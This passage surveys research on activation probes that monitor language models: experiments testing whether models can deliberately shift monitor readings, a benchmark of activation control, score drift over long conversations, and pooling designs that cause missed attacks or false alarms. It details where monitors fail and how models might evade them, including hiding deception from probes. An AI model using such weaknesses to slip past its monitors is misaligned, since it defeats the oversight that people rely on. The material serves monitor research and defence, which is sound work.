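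Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared several readings of 2,000 prompts with planted instructions and 1,000 harmless ones in the same format. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a probe for injected text had an AUROC of 0.898 on attacks that the model ignored but 0.637 on those it followed. An adapted role probe, which measured how much the outside text resembled a system prompt, scored 0.631 on the ignored attacks and 0.822 on those the model followed. The attacks also differed in wording and length, which may explain part of the contrast. Even so, an operator who wants to know whether a tool result has influenced the model can't rely on a probe that detects only whether the result contains an attack.

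## Models asked to move their own activation scores

In the experiments described so far, probe readings changed because of a role, an excuse or a web page, and nobody asked the model to change them. To test whether a model can change a reading on purpose, researchers have borrowed a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback. In a typical human experiment, a person watches a circle whose size depends on some pattern in their brain activity and tries to make it larger, without knowing what the size measures. With language models, researchers compute a score from a model's activations on a sentence, show the model that score as text, and ask it to produce a higher or lower one.

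A model could change its activation score by choosing different words, which requires no access to its activations. It could also process the same words differently. This would matter more for monitoring, because the model could then write something harmful that an activation monitor scored as harmless.

### Learning from labelled sentences

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, reported evidence of both abilities. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on short first-person sentences about moral and immoral acts. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over the tokens and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They labelled sentences above the median 1 and the rest 0. They then showed the model up to 256 labelled sentences, followed by an instruction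 to imitate one of the labels.

In one version, the model wrote a new sentence, and its activations moved towards the requested label. The effect was largest when the direction came from a probe for morality. In the other version, the researchers supplied a final sentence picked at random from the dataset. The activations still moved as instructed, but much less, and hardly at all in the early layers. Both effects were generally larger in later layers and bigger models. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can control some of their activations and might use this to evade monitors.

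Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the models may only have continued a pattern. Suppose the sentences labelled 1 describe helping strangers and those labelled 0 describe cheating on tests. A model that imitates the sentences labelled 1 will write something kind, as anyone who read the examples could, and a morality probe will give it a high score.

They also extended the objection to the supplied sentences. The model may have been planning a kind sentence when the researchers substituted another, and the activations on the substitute may still have reflected that plan. This is plausible, since *From Simulation to Enaction* found information about a coming reply in the activations before it. However, the objection matters more for claims about self-knowledge than for monitoring, because the monitor still misreads an unkind sentence if planning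 a kind one raises the morality reading.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested the same idea on a related task from the original study, in which the model predicts a new sentence's label instead of imitating one. When they shuffled the moral labels at random before training the probe, which gave a direction with no obvious meaning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. For labels based on the main direction of variation in the activations, a simple classifier that saw only the input words' embeddings did at least as well as the model. Singh and colleagues argue that the control results have the same weakness, though they didn't rerun that task.

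### Repeating one sentence for fifty turns

Aoki and colleagues gave a model no examples and no choice of words. They told it to maximise a score while replying with the same sentence on each of 50 turns. In the first condition, the score was 100 times the probe's probability that the sentence was, for example, positive in tone. In the second, it was 100 minus that number, and in the third it was random. A model that can control its activations should end with higher probe readings in the first condition than in the second.

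The team ran this on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using probes for sentiment, morality and truth at five depths. They also asked the models whether each sentence was, for example, positive or negative. Of 120 tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the right direction, including 24 of the 60 that concerned probe readings. In at least ten of the other 36 probe tests, the one-sided p-value was above 0.99, which means the readings moved clearly the wrong way.

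The effects were also small, with Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) below 0.5 throughout. When the researchers told the models that the score came from a probe on their activations, d for the probe readings was at most 0.25. For two bell-shaped distributions, a d of 0.25 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57, so the readings barely distinguish a model rewarded for positive sentiment from one rewarded for negative sentiment.

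This casts doubt on whether models can reliably control their activation scores, but it doesn't show that the earlier models succeeded by learning which sentences score well, because the tasks differed in other ways too. One supplied up to 256 labelled examples, while the other gave only a number after each repetition.

### A second model as the writer

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues designed the experiments in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* to distinguish three ways a model might move its score. It might learn from the conversation which sentences score well, choose its sentences using some access to its own activations, or change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. They count only the last two as control.

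In their first experiment, one model writes sentences and sees the scores, which are computed from the activations of another model, the subject. The researchers feed each sentence to the subject as though the subject had written it. The outside writer has no access to the subject's activations, so if such access helps, a model should move its own scores further than an equally skilled outsider can.

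Five models each played both roles, separately and at once, in sessions of 20 turns. The researchers scaled the 42 scores so that a typical sentence got 50 and the 1st and 99th percentiles were 100 points apart. Some scores used concept probes or random directions. Others measured how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next, or used directions that a separate text encoder couldn't reconstruct from the words.

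It was hard to guess how a sentence's content related to its score. In one session, Qwen3.5-27B tried to maximise a score along a random direction. An opening sentence about subcontractors scored 61, and Qwen's sentence about secrets in an ancient library scored 78. Its next sentence, about a mysterious artifact that whispers ancient secrets, scored 21.

### Subtracting everything except the feedback

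Readings can change during a session just because the conversation gets longer. For every real session, Baldelli and colleagues therefore ran at least one control session with the same instructions but with random numbers from 0 to 100 as the displayed scores. The control effect τ at a given turn is the average reading in the real sessions minus the average in the control sessions. They calculated it separately for the instructions to maximise and to minimise the score, and then took

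objective difference = τ_max − τ_min

In this made-up example, a sentence starts with a reading of 50 in every session, and these are its readings on the last turn:

| Instruction | Real scores shown | Random scores shown | Control effect τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 73 | 71 | 2 |
| Minimise | 70 | 69 | 1 |

The objective difference is 2 − 1 = 1 point. Without the control sessions, the first row would look like a 23-point success, although the reading rose almost as much when the scores were random. The second subtraction removes any effect that real scores have under both instructions. Real scores might have such an effect because they tend to vary less from turn to turn than random ones.

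To compare a model with outside writers of the same skill, the researchers fitted a simple sum to the pairs in which writer and subject were different models:

predicted shift = m + a + b

Here m is the average shift over those pairs, a is how much more than average this writer moves scores, and b is how much more than average this subject's scores move under any writer. If m = 8, a = 12 and b = 3, a model writing for itself should move its scores by 23 points. A clearly larger shift would be evidence that the model used access to its own activations. The sum assumes that the writer's skill and the subject's susceptibility add up, which may not hold when both are very high.

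### Outsiders do as well

By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its scores 11 points. The shifts for GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B stayed within a point of zero.

The two successful models also moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than the sum predicted, so there was no sign that access to their own activations helped them choose sentences. If Gemma had raised its scores by processing sentences differently, the scores should also have risen when Mistral or OLMo wrote the sentences. Neither writer moved them, so choosing the right sentences must explain at least part of Gemma's 24 points.

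Gemma's mean shift of 24 points can't have come from the easily guessed scores alone. Only six of the 42 scores used concept probes, and those six would have had to move by 168 points on average to produce it. Gemma evidently found sentences that moved some of the obscure scores too. One simple strategy is to repeat a sentence that scored well. Qwen repeated its previous sentence word for word in 29% of cases and Gemma in 22%, compared with 2% for Mistral and none for OLMo. But GPT-OSS did so in 15% of cases without moving its scores, so repeating sentences isn't enough to move them.

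This goes further than the shuffled-label test, where Llama couldn't learn an arbitrary direction from examples. The difference may come from using newer models or from letting them try a sentence and see its score. In either case, a model that can choose its words may be able to influence a monitor even when nobody can interpret the monitor's direction.

### A small effect on fixed words

In the second experiment, the researchers prevented the models from choosing their words, as Aoki and colleagues had, but did so by prefilling the replies. The models generated no text, so sessions with the same sentence and instructions differed only in the numbers shown after each turn. The researchers used 40 sentences, 30 turns and ten models with 9 to 32 billion parameters.

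Three of the ten models showed an effect. At the last turn, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest objective difference, averaging 1.8 points over the 42 scores. Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The objective difference is the gap between two opposite instructions, so even the largest effect was only about 0.9 points per instruction, compared with 24 for Gemma when it chose the sentences.

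The effect is small, but it is hard to dismiss for the two Qwen models. It appeared within a few turns, lasted until the end and was the same whether or not the instructions explained the score. A general reaction to doing well or badly probably can't explain it, because such a reaction should lower the score along a random direction about as often as it raises it. The effect is less convincing for Gemma. It appeared only in the last turns, and at the end only when the instructions explained the score.

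In the Qwen models, most of the movement occurred two thirds of the way through the network, and very little occurred one third of the way through. Ji-An and colleagues also found almost no effect in early layers when they supplied the sentence. A monitor that reads early layers might therefore be harder for a model to influence, but it would be useful only if those layers contain the information it needs.

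The researchers don't know how the displayed numbers change the model's processing of the sentence. They also can't rule out that random scores act differently under the two instructions, which would produce a difference even if the model had no control over its scores. Human studies often avoid this problem by showing one person's feedback to another. But with a fixed sentence and no randomness in the model, replaying a session's own scores would reproduce that session.

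### Six safety monitors

An operator would not use most of the scores in those two experiments, so Baldelli and colleagues repeated the fixed-sentence test with monitors for falsehood, deception, immoral actions, negative sentiment, negative emotion and formal style. They trained each monitor on one dataset and tested it on another from a different source. The AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.97, and the deception monitors were the weakest, at 0.71 to 0.82.

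The selected sentences already scored at least 40 out of 100 on the monitor, so the score could move up or down. In one deception scenario, a pet shop salesperson with a quota to meet denies that a breed prone to illness has health problems. Eight models had to give such answers word for word for 20 turns while trying to raise or lower the score. In half the conditions, the instructions named what the monitor detects and suggested what the model might focus on while answering.

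Averaged over the six monitors, no model lowered its score as instructed. Only Qwen3.5-27B had a positive objective difference, about one point from the sixth turn on. Its scores rose relative to the control sessions under both instructions, but more when it was told to maximise them. A model that can only raise its score could cause false alarms but couldn't evade the monitor this way.

Models were worse at moving their scores when they were told what the monitor detects. Three models had negative objective differences of up to one point, mostly because the instruction to minimise the score raised it when they knew the monitor's purpose. Mentioning deception may strengthen the signal that the monitor reads. Researchers have studied this possibility more directly by telling models what to think about while copying a sentence.

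All of these models were unmodified, and training can change the result. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found that ordinary models shown a monitor's past verdicts did not evade it, but a model trained to do so could.

### Reasoning before the fixed sentence

In the last experiment, each model can write a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens before the fixed sentence. The monitor reads only the sentence. The chain of thought, the sentence and the score stay in the context for the next turn. Each session lasts ten turns.

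This experiment directly tests whether a model can deliberately use its own text to change a later reading. The scored words are fixed, but the model chooses what comes immediately before them, sees the resulting score and can try something else. A model that discovered which kind of reasoning lowers the reading could write more of it. Yong and Bach's experiment with excuses was less direct, because they didn't ask the model to lower its score and they took the reading at the excuse itself.

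No model showed a positive effect that persisted across turns. Qwen3.5-27B's objective difference was positive from the second turn to the fifth, reaching 5 points, but negative from the seventh turn on. Most other models had negative differences, down to −5. Qwen3.5-27B did show a lasting positive effect on the falsehood monitor alone, when the monitor's purpose was hidden. But with 96 combinations of model, monitor and disclosure, a few lasting effects could have arisen by chance.

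These results are much less precise than those without reasoning. The confidence intervals were several points wide, so the tests could have missed a real effect of a point or two. The samples were also small, with 42 to 138 sentences per monitor. The extra noise probably comes from the reasoning itself, because different chains of thought put different text before the same sentence. If so, the models' own text was moving the readings, but not consistently in the requested direction.

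Several models also reasoned little. The median chain of thought was 20 tokens long for GPT-OSS-20B and under 100 for Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen3.5-9B often reasoned for too long, finishing within the limit less than half of the time. In a published extract, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning describes its score of 34 as fairly low and then returns to the instruction to repeat the sentence exactly, with hardly any search for a strategy.

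Some models may not have tried to move their scores. In a separate check, another language model judged whether replies from six of the eight models showed willingness to do the task. The share of willing replies ranged from 77% for Qwen3-32B to 99% for Qwen3.5-9B. Reluctance could explain part of the null result for some models, but probably not for all.

None of the models in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters. Larger models might do better, but the evidence on size is mixed. Ji-An and colleagues found stronger control in bigger models, but in the repeated-sentence tests by Aoki and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B each had 10 significant results out of 30, while Qwen3-8B had 19 and Qwen3-32B had 6.

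### Drift without any control

The monitors' readings of the fixed sentences nevertheless drifted by tens of points on the 100-point scale over a session, with both real and random scores. The largest lasting effect of deliberate control, averaged over the monitors, was about one point. An operator who set a threshold using the first reply could therefore get a different verdict on the same words later in the conversation, even if the model had learned nothing about the monitor.

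Aoki and colleagues saw a similar pattern. At the middle layer, the sentiment readings of neutral sentences rose over the 50 turns in all three conditions, including the one that rewarded negative sentiment. This confirms that the drift isn't limited to one set of monitors, although both experiments were unusual in repeating a sentence many times in a scoring game. Neither had a condition in which the sentence reappeared after an ordinary conversation of the same length, so they can't separate the effects of repetition, length and the game.

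Baldelli and colleagues attribute the drift to a known weakness of probes, which rely on patterns in their training text and transfer poorly to other settings. Their monitors were trained on sources such as reviews, social media posts and short dialogues, which are very different from one sentence repeated twenty times. Some of the drift may also come from how they selected the sentences. They kept only sentences that scored at least 40 in the session's opening prompt, and some of these may have scored that high only in that context and dropped when it changed.

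But unfamiliar contexts can't be the whole explanation. Aoki and colleagues trained their probes on repeated sentences with random scores, using activations from all 50 turns. Positive and negative sentences were equally common at every turn, so the training data didn't link later turns to positive sentiment, but the readings still rose. The models also became more likely to call the sentences positive when asked, which suggests that the repeated game changed how they treated the sentences and that the probes partly detected this change.

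As with the harmfulness readings, whether the drift is a misreading depends on what the monitor is for. A model may represent a neutral sentence as more cheerful when it repeats it, even though the sentence hasn't changed. Drift in a deception score is harder to classify, because a model told to repeat a false answer may no longer be trying to mislead anyone by the twentieth repetition.

The size of the drift also doesn't measure how much accuracy the monitors lost, because Baldelli and colleagues followed only sentences that already had fairly high scores. Running harmless sentences through the same sessions would show whether they drift by the same amount. If they do, adjusting the threshold during the conversation would be enough.

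## Models told to think about a concept while copying a sentence

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, models guided only by a numerical score could barely change the reading of a fixed sentence. Other researchers tell a model what to think about, such as bread, while it copies an unrelated sentence word for word. The copied words are the same with or without the instruction to think about something else, so any change in their reading is drift and can't come from word choice.

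*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic (2025), introduced the task. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 was told to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums. The signal for aquariums on the copied words was much stronger than when the prompt told the model not to think about them. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. The difference was much smaller or absent between prompts that only mention the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" and its negation. The request itself therefore seems to matter, since the word and a negation are not enough to explain the result.

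### A direction for bread

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned the task into the Activation Controllability Benchmark. They tested 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters, using 50 neutral sentences and 10 concrete concepts.

To find the direction for bread at a given layer, they run the model on "Tell me about bread" and save the activation at the last token of the prompt. They then subtract the average activation for the same prompt with 99 unrelated words:

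c = h_bread − (mean of h over the other words)

As with the persona vectors, the subtraction cancels what the prompts share. The reading for a copied token with activation r is its projection onto the direction:

p = r · c / |c| = |r| cos θ

where θ is the angle between r and c. Suppose h_bread is (5, 4) and the average for the other words is (2, 0). Then c is (3, 4), which has length 5. A token with activation (2, 1) has a reading of (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. If the instruction changes the activation to (3, 4), the reading rises to 5.

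Lindsey used only the cosine, which ignores the length of the activation. The choice of measure affects whether a concept looks suppressed. When Gemma 3 27B was told not to think about a concept, the cosine stayed above its usual level in late layers, but the activations became shorter, which brought the projection closer to normal. A linear probe's score also depends on length, so the projection is the better guide to what such a monitor would read.

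Kowalski and colleagues kept copies that were at least 85% similar to the original, so a few words could differ. This rule excluded nearly a third of Olmo 3 7B's trials. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, a replication of Lindsey's experiment, removed any differences in wording by prefilling the sentence. In all 14 open models it tested, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, the concept's signal still rose when the prompt included an instruction to think about the concept.

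### Six measures of control

Five of the benchmark's measures express an effect in units of the model's normal variation. The basic quantity for one concept at one layer is

d′ = (mean reading with the instruction − mean reading without it) / s

where s is the standard deviation across sentences without the instruction. If the mean rises from 2 to 5 and s is 0.5, d′ is 6. The sixth measure, Dial Rank, is a rank correlation. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the 25 models.

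| Measure | What it captures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | Rise in the reading after "think about" the concept | 0.74 | 16.06 |
| Suppress | Fall below the no-instruction level after "do not think about" it | −0.35 | 1.45 |
| Dial Rank | Whether readings follow requested intensities from 1 to 4 in the right order | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Temporal Control | Extra signal in the part of the sentence that the instruction names | −0.22 | 6.77 |
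| Coverage | Engage for the part of speech where it is weakest | −0.54 | 4.03 |
| Layer Targeting | Extra signal at the layer that the instruction names | −0.035 | 0.054 |

Engage and Suppress average d′ over the ten concepts and use the best layer for each model, so small positive values are hard to distinguish from chance. Temporal Control compares the signal inside and outside the named third of the sentence, then subtracts the same comparison for a plain "think about" instruction, because a concept may naturally be stronger at one end of the sentence. Layer Targeting compares a layer's response when the instruction names that layer with its average response when the instruction names any of the layers.

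Large values of d′ call for some caution because the neutral sentences have little to do with bread, so their readings probably vary much less than readings from ordinary traffic would. An effect of 14 standard deviations here could be much smaller relative to the variation in an operator's traffic.

To combine the measures, the researchers convert each into a number p, where 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control, and calculate

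S = 2(p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅p₆)^(1/6) − 1

A weak result on any measure lowers the whole score. For example, a model with perfect results on four measures and zero on Suppress and Layer Targeting would get S = 2 × 0.25^(1/6) − 1, or about 0.59. For Engage, Coverage and Temporal Control, the researchers defined full control as slightly more than the best model achieved, so S ranks these models against each other and doesn't measure how close they are to complete control.

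### Strong effects, poorly aimed

The scores ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B, close to the limit of 0.59. Nearly every model could strengthen a concept, with Engage above 1.3 for all but the two GPT-OSS models. Most models could also follow the numbered intensities. The word "intensely" was less reliable and weakened the concept in Mistral Small 3.1.

Suppression mostly returned a concept to the level it had when the prompt never mentioned it. Only Gemma 4 31B had a Suppress score above 0.6, and six models didn't get below the normal level even at their best layer. Several kinds of activation monitor often missed concepts that models were told to suppress. A miss is a misreading only if the model is still using the concept, and the copying task doesn't require a model to use a concept such as bread.

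The models had only rough control over timing. They were best at placing a concept at the end of the sentence. When told to start after the fourth word or stop halfway, they made large errors in both directions. No model could concentrate a concept at a chosen layer or on a chosen type of word.

By default, the models showed the concept most strongly on punctuation and on words such as "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that these tokens have spare capacity, because the model needs little information at them to copy the sentence. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, found something similar with a very different method. They studied models that produce both text and images, and used each model's image generator to turn the activation at a single token into a picture. When one model copied a sentence while thinking about a bicycle, the activation at "the"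 produced a picture of a bicycle in all three attempts. It never did so when the model was told to think about a rose or had no such instruction. In a second model, the activation at the final full stop produced a picture of a bread roll. These are individual examples, but they don't depend on a concept direction like the benchmark's.

The effect also appeared on a harder task. Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials at five levels of difficulty while thinking about one of 30 concepts. Its accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest, and was about the same with and without the instruction. The concept's signal stayed above normal on average, although the uncertainty range for the increase included zero at the hardest level. The model wrote its own solutions in this test, so differences in wording could have contributed to the increase.

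### No clear rise with capability

Larger and newer models did not generally score higher. GLM 5.2, the largest at 744 billion parameters, scored 0.271, half the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, the researchers' forum post, reports that the newest model scored lowest in five of the seven families. The replication found no clear trend with size either, and among Claude models the less capable ones usually had a larger gap between "think" and "don't think".

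Within a single model, though, the ability grew during training. Two Olmo models scored about 0.09 to 0.23 early in their first training stage, about 0.38 before they were trained to act as assistants, and 0.42 and 0.40 at the end. As far as Kowalski and colleagues know, no developer had trained any of the 25 models to control its activations.

The researchers suspect that control in newer models may take subtler forms that simple directions don't capture. Some of the decline could also come from the layer they measured. In recent Claude models and the largest Qwen3 models, the concept's signal fades before the last layer. The benchmark measures Temporal Control and Coverage at 90% of the network's depth, so a model whose signal fades earlier would score lower on both. The choice of layer can't explain the GPT-OSS results, because Engage uses each model's best layer and was still very low.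 The GPT-OSS models also write a chain of thought before the copy, and the researchers ran them at low reasoning effort, so their results are harder to compare with the others.

### A representation of bread or of the instruction

A commenter on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* objected that the models may only be representing the task. A model asked to think about bread at intensity 4 could store something like "side topic: bread, strength: 4", and this record would affect its activations as it writes. An instruction to avoid bread may also lead the model to keep track of bread. If it did so along a different direction from the one for bread as a topic, the reading would fall even though the information remained.

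There is some evidence that the information remains. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a concept that the model was told to suppress was harder to recover from the activations than one that the prompt simply mentioned, but much easier than one that was absent. The benchmark has no condition in which the prompt mentions bread without giving an instruction about it, so we can't tell from its results how much of a rise comes from the mention alone.

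Kowalski and colleagues replied that the objection could be right, but that an internal record of the instruction is still the kind of thing they want to measure. A model might be able to think about bread, or think hard about it, without being able to set the strength of that thought to an exact level. The commenter answered that the results would then fit the weaker claim that different prompts lead to different representations. The researchers weren't sure how that claim differed from theirs. They argued that a model that can rephrase its chain of thought on request has easily verifiable control over it. A test could require a model to use the ability naturally while pursuing some other task, but they considered that closer to measuring propensity, what a model tends to do, than capability.

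The monitor's reading changes under either explanation, but an operator needs to know which is right to predict when else it will change. Lindsey suggested that the instruction might mark the tokens of the coming sentence as important, so that certain attention heads attend to them. The replication favours this account because the effect appears even in a model with 270 million parameters, which seems unlikely to monitor its own thoughts. If this account is correct, the ability is a by-product of following instructions, and other text that directs attention to a concept might have the same effect. Nobody has yet traced the attention heads to confirm it.

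### From an instruction to a model's own text

These experiments show that a sentence in the context can strongly change the reading on later words, even when those words stay the same. They don't show that a model's own earlier output does this. The reason is where the instruction sits and what it says, not who wrote it. It comes in the user's turn, immediately before the copy, and says openly what to think about, whereas a model's earlier replies usually contain answers, plans and results, and may be thousands of tokens back. Prompts that only mentioned a word had weak effects, so earlier text that happens to contain the word "bread" may have little effect.

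Researchers would have to show that the effect survives a change of place and wording before using the instruction as a stand-in for a model's own text. They could let a model write about bread during an ordinary task, leave that passage in the model's turn, and take the monitor's reading on a fixed sentence some distance later. The control would be a passage of equal length that mentions bread only in passing. If the first passage raised the reading about as much as the instruction does, the benchmark would be a reasonable guide to this kind of drift. To claim that models do this deliberately, researchers would also have to show that a model writes such passages without being asked and does so because of their effect on the reading.

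The choice of concept also matters, because a model can copy a sentence equally well whether or not it represents bread, but it may need to represent deception in order to deceive. In a small test, the replication's researchers told Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to answer certain questions wrongly on purpose while keeping a deception probe's score low. The models still gave deliberately wrong answers in 88% to 96% of cases, and the probe detected them about as well as before or better. Both models had shown clear control over harmless concepts, so such control doesn't imply that a model can hide deception from a probe.

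That result applies to unmodified models following a plain request. Training a model, as in *Neural Chameleons*, or optimising its inputs can produce activations that monitors misread.

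## Monitor designs for long and changing contexts

Operators can't stop earlier text from changing a model's activations, but they can choose how a monitor uses those activations. They decide how to pool scores across tokens, which labels to train on, whether a second monitor also reads the text, and how much of the earlier conversation to include when scoring a reply. Each choice helps with some kinds of drift but does little about others.

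### Pooling over a chain of thought

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The probes used activations on the prompt and the chain of thought to predict whether the answer that followed would be harmful. Across the models and four kinds of training data, the mean AUROC was 0.720 for probes that read only the last token, 0.913 for average pooling and 0.925 for maximum pooling.

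Reading only the last token was worse than both average and maximum pooling in all 28 combinations of model and training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores differed by an average of 0.26 between adjacent tokens, so the result depended heavily on which token came last. The small gap between average and maximum pooling is weaker evidence because the two used different kinds of classifier.

A rounding error led an earlier version of the paper to report near-chance performance for average pooling. The classifier subtracted two numbers in the thousands that differed by about 1, but its number format could only represent values that large in steps of 8 or 16. Rounding flipped very few verdicts in Khatri's tests, but it can evidently ruin a badly scaled monitor.

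To follow a score through the reasoning, the researchers used a cumulative maximum. A small network first turns each token's activation into a list of features. For each feature k, the monitor keeps the largest value up to the current token t:

m_t,k = max_i≤t z_i,k

Here z_i,k is feature k at token i. A final layer turns the list of maxima into a harm score. The maxima can never fall, but the score can, because some features lower it. Suppose two features have weights 1 and −1. If the first token has features (2, 0), the score is 2. If the second has (1, 3), the maxima become (2, 3) and the score drops to −1. In the experiments, the average harm score fell clearly at the start of the reasoning when the model went on to answer safely.

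This kind of pooling adds its own source of drift. A high maximum set by an early passage stays in the monitor's memory for the rest of the context, so a later sentence can get a different score even if its own activations are unchanged. Restarting the pool at each reply would prevent this, but the monitor would then miss harm that builds up across replies.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on the shape of the whole curve, using features such as slope, variability and final value. They tried it on 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. Where the original probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. Where the original was above 0.80, the average gain was zero and some results got significantly worse. In one case, a Gemma probe ranked harmful and harmless cases mostly in the wrong order on an unfamiliar dataset,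 with an AUROC of 0.307. The curve classifier reached 0.802 there without any training on that dataset. The shape of a curve may therefore help separate harmful from harmless cases even when its level does not, though this test changed the dataset rather than the text before a fixed reply.

The hardest cases had a safe-looking chain of thought but a harmful answer. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe answers, the original probe caught 38.4% of 508 such cases and the curve classifier caught 42.1%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

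### Dilution and false alarms

Average and maximum pooling go wrong in opposite ways as a text gets longer. Suppose that a harmful passage has 50 tokens, each scoring 6, that every other token scores −1, and that the monitor flags an average above 0. The average over n tokens is

(50 × 6 − (n − 50)) / n

which falls below 0 once n exceeds 350. The harmful passage hasn't changed, but the harmless text around it has diluted the signal.

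A monitor that takes the maximum score would still find the passage, but harmless text would also have more chances to cause an alarm. If each harmless token independently had a probability p of scoring above the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless tokens would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses p = 0.0001.

| Tokens | Average score with the harmful passage | Chance of a false alarm from the maximum, without it |
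|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.75 | 2% |
| 2,000 | −0.83 | 18% |
| 20,000 | −0.98 | 86% |

Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores rather than independent ones, so false alarms cluster and the real rate usually rises more slowly with text length than the formula predicts. It still rises, so a threshold chosen on short texts will be too low for long ones.

Averaging scores over a short window and then taking the maximum over all windows is a compromise between averaging over the whole text and taking the highest single-token score. With a window of ten tokens, one token that scores 6 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.3 and causes no alarm. Ten tokens from a harmful passage that score 6 each still average 6, however long the rest of the text is.

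### Gemini's probes on very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this trade-off with probes for Gemini on inputs of up to about a million tokens. They built the inputs by surrounding short requests with code repositories. Training on long inputs raised the cost 22-fold because their activations don't fit in the chips' memory, so the researchers looked for designs that would work on long inputs after training only on shorter ones. They also set the thresholds on short inputs, so the error rates show what happens when an operator carries a threshold over unchanged.

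| Design | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within windows, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

An attention probe learns how relevant each token is and takes a weighted average, which should let it ignore harmless code. However, its weights are spread over the whole input, so hundreds of thousands of slightly relevant tokens can together outweigh a few very relevant ones. The paper describes the probe's problem on long inputs as false alarms, but in its results the probe missed most attacks and raised no false alarms.

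The moving average comes from earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. It found nearly all the long attacks but flagged too much harmless text. Kramár and colleagues chose the design that uses attention within windows for their further experiments. It scores each window of ten tokens ending at token t as

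u_t = Σ r_j s_j / Σ r_j

where both sums run over the ten tokens, r_j is the learned relevance of token j and s_j is its score. The monitor's reading is the largest u_t. Because the weights only compete within a window, text elsewhere in the input can't dilute them.

Taking the maximum score over single tokens can still work on long inputs. A probe trained with windows but run with plain maxima at test time missed 1.7% of long attacks and flagged 1.9% of long harmless inputs. The number of false alarms depends both on the pooling rule and on how training affects the highest scores of harmless text.

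The chosen probe still missed 26.3% of attacks that start innocently and become malicious over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. These failures matter more for drift than the good results on long inputs, because a code repository mostly adds length, while a conversation or a story changes what a request means. Pooling only combines the probe's token scores, so no pooling rule can correct a probe whose direction has reversed, as Gemma's did for questions about chakras.

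### Training on what the model does next

The labels used to train a monitor can determine whether drift helps or harms it. A monitor that flags only high harmfulness scores would miss the excuses in Yong and Bach's experiments, because the excuses lowered the score. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer will be safe could learn to use such a drop as a sign of an unsafe answer.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained probes of this kind on s1.1-7B and four other open reasoning models. They gave the models harmful requests, cut off each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer from there. A linear probe read the last token before each cut and predicted whether the answer would be a refusal or a harmful response. The researchers didn't test whether the probe responded to excuses.

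They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals that the monitor found. A perfect score is 100. For s1.1-7B on one set of requests, the probe scored 69.1, GPT-4.1-nano reading the text scored 52.1 and random guessing scored 27.0. In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

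As the reasoning got longer, the probe's score stayed at about 70, while the scores of classifiers that read the text fell slightly. The researchers also took the probe they had trained on complete chains of thought and applied it to partial ones. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, and it did better than probes trained specifically for each point in the reasoning. For this task, then, a direction learned from complete chains of thought also worked in shorter contexts.

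The probe had higher F1 scores than the text monitors, but its lead was less consistent on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. On two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a text classifier that checked each paragraph matched or beat the probe on that measure. Part of the difference in F1 may therefore come from the thresholds used for each monitor.

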